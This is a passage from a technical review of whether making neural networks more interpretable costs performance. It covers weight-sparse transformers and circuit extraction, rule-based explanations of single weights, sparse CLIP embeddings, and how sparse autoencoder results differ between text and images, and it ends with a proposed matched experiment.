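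Drori also found that the removal procedure can produce circuits that the original model does not use. In one test, the correct next word was set to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, instead of the "he" or "she" the model would normally predict. The procedure still found a circuit that gave these nonsense answers with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 units compared with about ten for the sensible version of the task. In another test, many circuits failed completely on sentences with two people of the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

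As Drori notes, these results concern the method for finding circuits, not sparse training itself. But they make the 16-fold difference a less certain measure of how much easier sparse models are to understand. The difference may also depend on how researchers analyze dense models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that circuits in ordinary language models are as sparse when described in terms of neurons as in terms of SAE dimensions.

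#### Single weights

A study from July 2026 avoids circuits altogether. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write rules that might describe those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".
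3. Restore the weight only where the rule applies. This should recover at least 75% of the lost performance.
4. Restore it only where the rule does not apply. This should recover at most 25%.
5. Reject any rule that applies to more than half of the text, and test the best remaining rule on new text.

The rules held up reliably for 15.0% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' code model and 9.6% in Drori's sparse story model. The figures were 1.5% for a dense story model with the same architecture and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. The sparse models had higher percentages than the dense models whichever of four language models wrote the rules.

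Most of the sparse models' non-zero weights still lack a reliable rule, although some may have functions that these simple rules cannot express. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. The more important difference from dense models may be that far fewer weights remain to be explained. About 98% of the weights in the sparse story model are zero, so only about 1.8 of every 100 weights are non-zero and unexplained, compared with about 98.5 in its dense counterpart.

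### Which resource stays fixed

Whether an interpretability constraint lowers performance depends on what the two models have in common. Gao and colleagues' results support three different answers:

- If the models have the same total number of weights, the sparse one is less capable.
- If they have the same number of non-zero weights, the larger and therefore sparser one does better on both ability and circuit size.
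- If they use the same amount of computation, the dense one is far more capable, because a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to reach the same ability.

Much of the extra computing time arises because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply whole blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights waste most of that capacity. On one common chip, the units that multiply blocks are about 16 times as fast as the units that can handle scattered weights. Better software could recover part of the loss, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised chips could not close the gap, since these chips would need extra space for wiring. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability.

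The width of an embedding matters much as the number of neurons did in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks. In the small CLIP experiments, non-negative outputs lowered accuracy at the normal width and became competitive only with many more dimensions. A comparison at equal width therefore favours dense embeddings over sparse ones, and the reverse is true if width is unlimited. In practice, memory limits width. Qin and colleagues could fit at most 72 times the normal width on processors with 80 gigabytes of memory.

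The number of active dimensions matters most to someone interpreting a representation. Sparse CLIP has about half as many as its dense baseline, but a limit of ten or twenty would be a much stricter test. Reducing the active share from 0.66% to 0.47%, or from about 365 dimensions to 260, already lowered retrieval scores by another two to three points.

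## Why text and images may give different answers

Researchers who make text embeddings more readable usually report that performance falls on at least some tasks. Among image models, Shen and colleagues found that the more accurate ones were more interpretable, while Colin and colleagues found no clear relationship. The text and image studies also differ in design, measures and tasks, and those differences alone could explain the contrast, even if the trade-off doesn't depend on whether the input is text or an image.

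### Comparing settings and comparing models

Most of the text results come from varying one method's settings, such as the number of active dimensions, while the two image results come from comparing different models. The two designs can give opposite answers about the same data. In this invented example, three models each have a loose and a strict sparsity setting, and readability is the share of dimensions whose meaning people can state:

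| Model | Readability, loose | Accuracy, loose | Readability, strict | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| B | 50% | 78% | 60% | 74% |
| C | 60% | 86% | 70% | 82% |

Within each model, the strict setting raises readability by 10 points and lowers accuracy by 4. Across models at the same setting, a model that is 10 points more readable is also 8 points more accurate. Pooling all six results therefore gives a positive correlation of 0.66 between readability and accuracy, even though the two trade off within every model. This could happen if model C had better training data, which improved both. Someone choosing between the models would see no trade-off, but model C's developers would still have to give up some accuracy to make it more readable.

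The main results described in earlier sections fit this pattern better than they fit a simple split between text and images:

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| One method, different settings | Fewer active dimensions made search worse | Using fewer concepts lowered accuracy, and a sparser version of CLIP was worse at retrieval |
| Different models or methods | Better questions improved both performance and readability, but the most predictive topic models were the least readable | Positive relationship in one study, none in another |

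The pattern has exceptions. For question-based text embeddings, raising a very low threshold for a "yes" both increased the similarity score and reduced the cognitive load. The bottom row also contains few comparisons, and its text comparisons are between methods that differ in many ways.

### Measures biased in opposite directions

Once a text embedding has no useless dimensions left, lowering its cognitive load means discarding distinctions, so performance tends to fall. Shen and colleagues calculate their score for images from accuracy, which biases the score to rise with performance.

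Counting active dimensions gives much the same result for images as for text. Of Panousis and Marcos's bird classifiers trained on human labels, the one with fewer active concepts was slightly less accurate.

Different measures can also give different results for the same representation. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied 15 vision-language models, in which a language model receives an image as a series of vectors called visual tokens. They described each token by the five words with the most similar vectors, and counted it as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that any of those words fitted the image. By this test, 32% of tokens were interpretable when the word vectors came from the language model's input vocabulary, and 24% when they came from its output vocabulary. The figure was 68% when they came from the model's internal representations of words in about three million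 captions.

The models' performance was the same in all three cases, so the choice of measure could change any correlation between readability and performance. For example, models built on OLMo were far more readable than those built on Qwen2 by the input-vocabulary measure, but most tokens were readable in all of them by the caption-based measure. The 68% may be too high, since GPT-5 also accepted words for things elsewhere in the image.

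### How many distinctions the task needs

Sorting images into classes can require much less information than ranking them by similarity. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs, 100 of them of dogs, and a readable embedding records only the main subject. That is enough to classify every photograph by subject. But for the caption "a brown dog on a beach", all 100 dog photographs tie, so the chance of ranking the right one first is 1%. If the embedding also records which of five equally common colours the dog is, 20 photographs tie and the chance is 5%. Adding which of four equally common settings the dog is in leaves five tied and raises the chance to 20%. Classification accuracy is 100% in all three cases, so it doesn't measure these differences in ranking.

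Sparse CLIP, from Qin and colleagues, fits this explanation because it matches its dense counterpart on classification but does worse at retrieval. The three conversions of CLIP that Peirone and colleagues compared also lost more on retrieval than on classification, keeping 69% to 82% of CLIP's ImageNet accuracy but only 54% to 72% of its success at finding the right caption for an image.

Results for text embeddings also depend on the task. Converting GloVe embeddings with SPINE improved classification but hurt performance on word similarity, and question-based embeddings lost far more performance on retrieval than on clustering. Since results vary by task for both text and images, the choice of tasks probably explains part of the apparent contrast between them.

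This does not explain all the results. Sparse autoencoders also failed to improve on ordinary classifiers in the 113 text classification tasks described earlier, although those tasks had only two classes. Sparse CLIP's lower cap on the logit scale could have caused some of its retrieval loss.

### Words have names and pixels do not

Text consists of words, and counting them gives a fairly good readable representation. BM25, which does little more than this, reached 80% of the dense model AnglE's average retrieval score. Pixels offer no equivalent, because shifting a photograph slightly can change most of its pixel values without changing what it shows. A dimension for a single pixel would therefore be easy to label but nearly useless.

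Words also make it easier to name the dimensions a model has learned. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a vision-language model that processes image patches and text in the same layers. They then asked a second vision-language model to summarise the image regions and text that activated each dimension. In one layer, it produced usable summaries for only 66.4% of dimensions. Describing each region in words first, then summarising the descriptions, raised this to 98.8%. For a dimension that responded to Big Ben, the model using the direct method found nothing in common between the image regions, but easily recognised the repeated words "Big Ben" in the text.

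Liao and colleagues also applied the same readability measure to images and text, which is rare. The measure uses embeddings from a separate model, SigLIP 2, to compare the inputs that activate a dimension. For dimensions that respond to both, the standard SAEs scored 0.49 to 0.51 on images and 0.86 to 0.87 on text. They conclude that single-concept dimensions are harder to learn for images.

That conclusion needs a baseline similarity for each kind of input. If unrelated texts had an average similarity of 0.8 in this space and unrelated image regions 0.3, the text score would be only about 0.07 above its baseline, and the image score about 0.2 above. Liao and colleagues also did not test downstream tasks, so their results cannot show whether readability reduces performance more for text or for images.

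If words make text easier to interpret, the trade-off should be smaller for text than for images, but the apparent pattern is the opposite. The readability of words might still contribute indirectly, because a new readable text embedding is compared with BM25 as well as with dense models, which makes its weaknesses easier to notice.

### What language leaves out

People usually name image concepts with words, and words may miss visual details that a task needs. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) gives examples of dimensions that respond only to images, including one for badly cropped photographs. A caption would seldom mention the cropping. Other details, such as the exact texture of a fabric, are easy to recognise but hard to describe.

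Colin and colleagues observed that people can sometimes tell where a feature will appear in an image without being able to say what it is. But the two abilities usually went together, with a correlation of 0.84 between localizability and plausibility across the six models. The mismatch therefore probably does not explain most of the differences between the models.

Shen and colleagues found that keeping fewer concepts lowered a model's accuracy even when the concepts were groups of image patches, which do not depend on words. This suggests that language is not the only source of lost accuracy.

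The limits of language, like the lack of named units, should make the trade-off larger for images. They may explain why a particular image classifier loses accuracy, but not why Shen and colleagues found a positive relationship between accuracy and interpretability.

### Describing images with a language model's dimensions

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dimensions learned from text could make image representations readable. Its method, VISTA, uses a common type of vision-language model. A frozen image encoder computes a vector for each image patch, a small trainable layer called a projector turns these vectors into visual tokens, and a frozen language model processes the tokens together with any text.

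Normally, the projector learns only from the language model's errors in describing images and answering questions. VISTA adds the average of

‖SAE(*v*) − *v*‖²,

where *v* is a visual token's representation in one of the language model's first five layers, and SAE(*v*) is its reconstruction by an SAE trained only on text. This pushes the projector to produce tokens that the SAE can describe with its existing, labelled dimensions.

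Kravets and colleagues measured readability by having another model check whether at least one of the three strongest labels matched something in the image. The match rate roughly tripled with the image encoder DINOv2 and the language model Gemma-2-2B. The test is lenient because a broad label can match many images.

In a stronger test, Kravets and colleagues edited the tokens. To the tokens for patches that showed one object, such as a cat, they added the text direction for another, such as "dog". The model's description changed as intended, at least partly, in 87 of 100 images. Without the VISTA penalty, the edit worked in only 3. The labels therefore give some information about how the language model uses the tokens.

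The penalty's effect on performance depended on the language model. Each cell below gives the score without the penalty, then with it. GQA tests reasoning about images, POPE tests whether the model reports objects that are not there, and LLaVA-Bench tests how well the model follows instructions.

| Language model | Image encoder | GQA | POPE (F1) | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | CLIP | 43.0 → 41.0 | 80.2 → 75.1 | 38.6 → 34.5 |
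| | DINOv2 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 72.5 → 74.9 | 39.2 → 41.1 |
| | I-JEPA | 40.5 → 39.2 | 76.4 → 69.1 | 35.6 → 30.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CLIP | 49.6 → 44.2 | 82.5 → 77.0 | 43.9 → 42.7 |
| | DINOv2 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.0 → 82.0 | 41.0 → 44.2 |
| | I-JEPA | 44.9 → 42.4 | 78.5 → 79.0 | 37.7 → 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CLIP | 41.3 → 44.5 | 76.5 → 79.6 | 40.9 → 44.1 |
| | DINOv2 | 41.0 → 51.6 | 78.5 → 83.3 | 36.6 → 42.6 |
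| | I-JEPA | 39.6 → 44.5 | 77.6 → 78.0 | 32.3 → 41.0 |

All nine scores rose for Llama, but only two of nine rose for each Gemma model. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the penalty can act as a helpful regulariser. Ordinary training may instead have worked badly for Llama. Without the penalty, its GQA scores were no better than those of the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, and its visual tokens stayed unlike text in every layer. If the penalty fixed this problem, Llama's gains are weak evidence of how much performance a well-trained model would lose by being made more readable.

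VISTA also depends on the concepts the text SAE has learned. Kravets and colleagues note that a rare visual concept may activate a broader, less precise dimension. Describing images through language could lose detail in this way.

### Whether images and text share dimensions

Text and images would be easiest to compare fairly if the same dimension had the same meaning in both. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) looked for such dimensions by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on four models, including CLIP. Each dimension's score was its average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and on text. A score of 0 means the dimension is active only on text, 1 means only on images, and 0.5 means equally on both. Most dimensions scored close to 0 or 1, and those dimensions accounted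 for almost all of the total activation. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports the same split for standard SAEs on the same four models.

This split can reduce performance even if every dimension is readable. If a photograph activates "dog in images" and its caption activates "dog in text", a search that compares their sparse codes directly would fail to match them.

One cause is that models represent the same concept differently in images and text. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the image and text directions for 65 kinds of object, such as those that people had labelled in photographs and mentioned in captions. The average cosine distance was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees. If an SAE used a single direction halfway between the two, it would lose about 26% of the squared length of each. Forcing images and text to share dimensions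 therefore makes reconstruction worse. Lee and colleagues instead trained separate SAEs for images and text and matched their dimensions afterwards, which improved both reconstruction and retrieval.

Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that the SAE's limit on active dimensions can also make a shared concept look specific to either images or text. Suppose an SAE keeps only the two strongest dimensions, and "surfboard" has a value of 0.5 for both a photograph and its caption. If the photograph's other values are 0.4 and 0.3, "surfboard" stays active. If the caption has two other dimensions at 0.7 and 0.6, the SAE sets "surfboard" to zero. The dimension then looks specific to images, although the caption's embedding also contained the concept.

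The training method affects how many dimensions text and images share. In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik and Barch (2026) obtained more shared dimensions than standard SAEs do. In Sparse CLIP, most dimensions responded to both images and text after only 1% of training.

A dimension can respond to both images and text without having the same meaning in each. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) gives examples of dimensions that respond to the same concepts in both. But in Liao and colleagues' standard SAEs, 66% to 77% of the dimensions that could be described responded to both, and only about a third of those had matching descriptions. So only 20% to 25% of the describable dimensions had a similar meaning in images and text. One dimension from their modified SAE responded to pugs in images and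 to the word "umpire" in text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* warns that even dimensions with the same label can play different causal roles.

### A matched experiment

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to study text and images in the same way:

1. Collect photographs with detailed descriptions, so that both datasets cover the same things.
2. Train about 30 small image models and 30 small text models that differ in size and amount of data. With fewer than about 29 models, a true correlation of 0.5 would often go undetected.
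3. Train each model at several sparsity settings, keeping the embedding width the same.
4. Measure readability with an intruder test on people and a count of active dimensions. Neither uses task accuracy.
5. Test every model on sorting items into 10 classes, sorting them into 1,000 classes, and ranking them by similarity.
6. As simple readable baselines, count the words in each description and the objects that a detector finds in each photograph.
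7. Have people predict which new photographs activate a dimension, using either a written description or example images.

The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Result that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | For both text and images, readability lowers performance within a model but not across models | Supported for images, little evidence for text |
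| Measures | The difference between text and images shrinks when both use the same measures | Known biases, but no direct test |
| Tasks | For both text and images, losses grow as tasks need finer distinctions | Supported for both, but with other possible causes |
| Named units | Word counts come closer to dense performance than object counts do | Conjecture |
| Limits of language | People predict activations better from examples than from descriptions, and performance falls most on tasks that need the missing details | Conjecture |

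An easier first step would be to use the models Qin and colleagues have already trained. Sparse CLIP uses the same dimensions for images and captions, and it has a dense counterpart trained on the same data. Researchers could run the intruder test on each dimension twice, once with images and once with captions. They could then compare how well the sparse and dense models rank images by similarity to other images, and captions by similarity to other captions. Three models are too few to test the effect of study design, but they could show whether the same kind of sparsity reduces performance more for text than for images.
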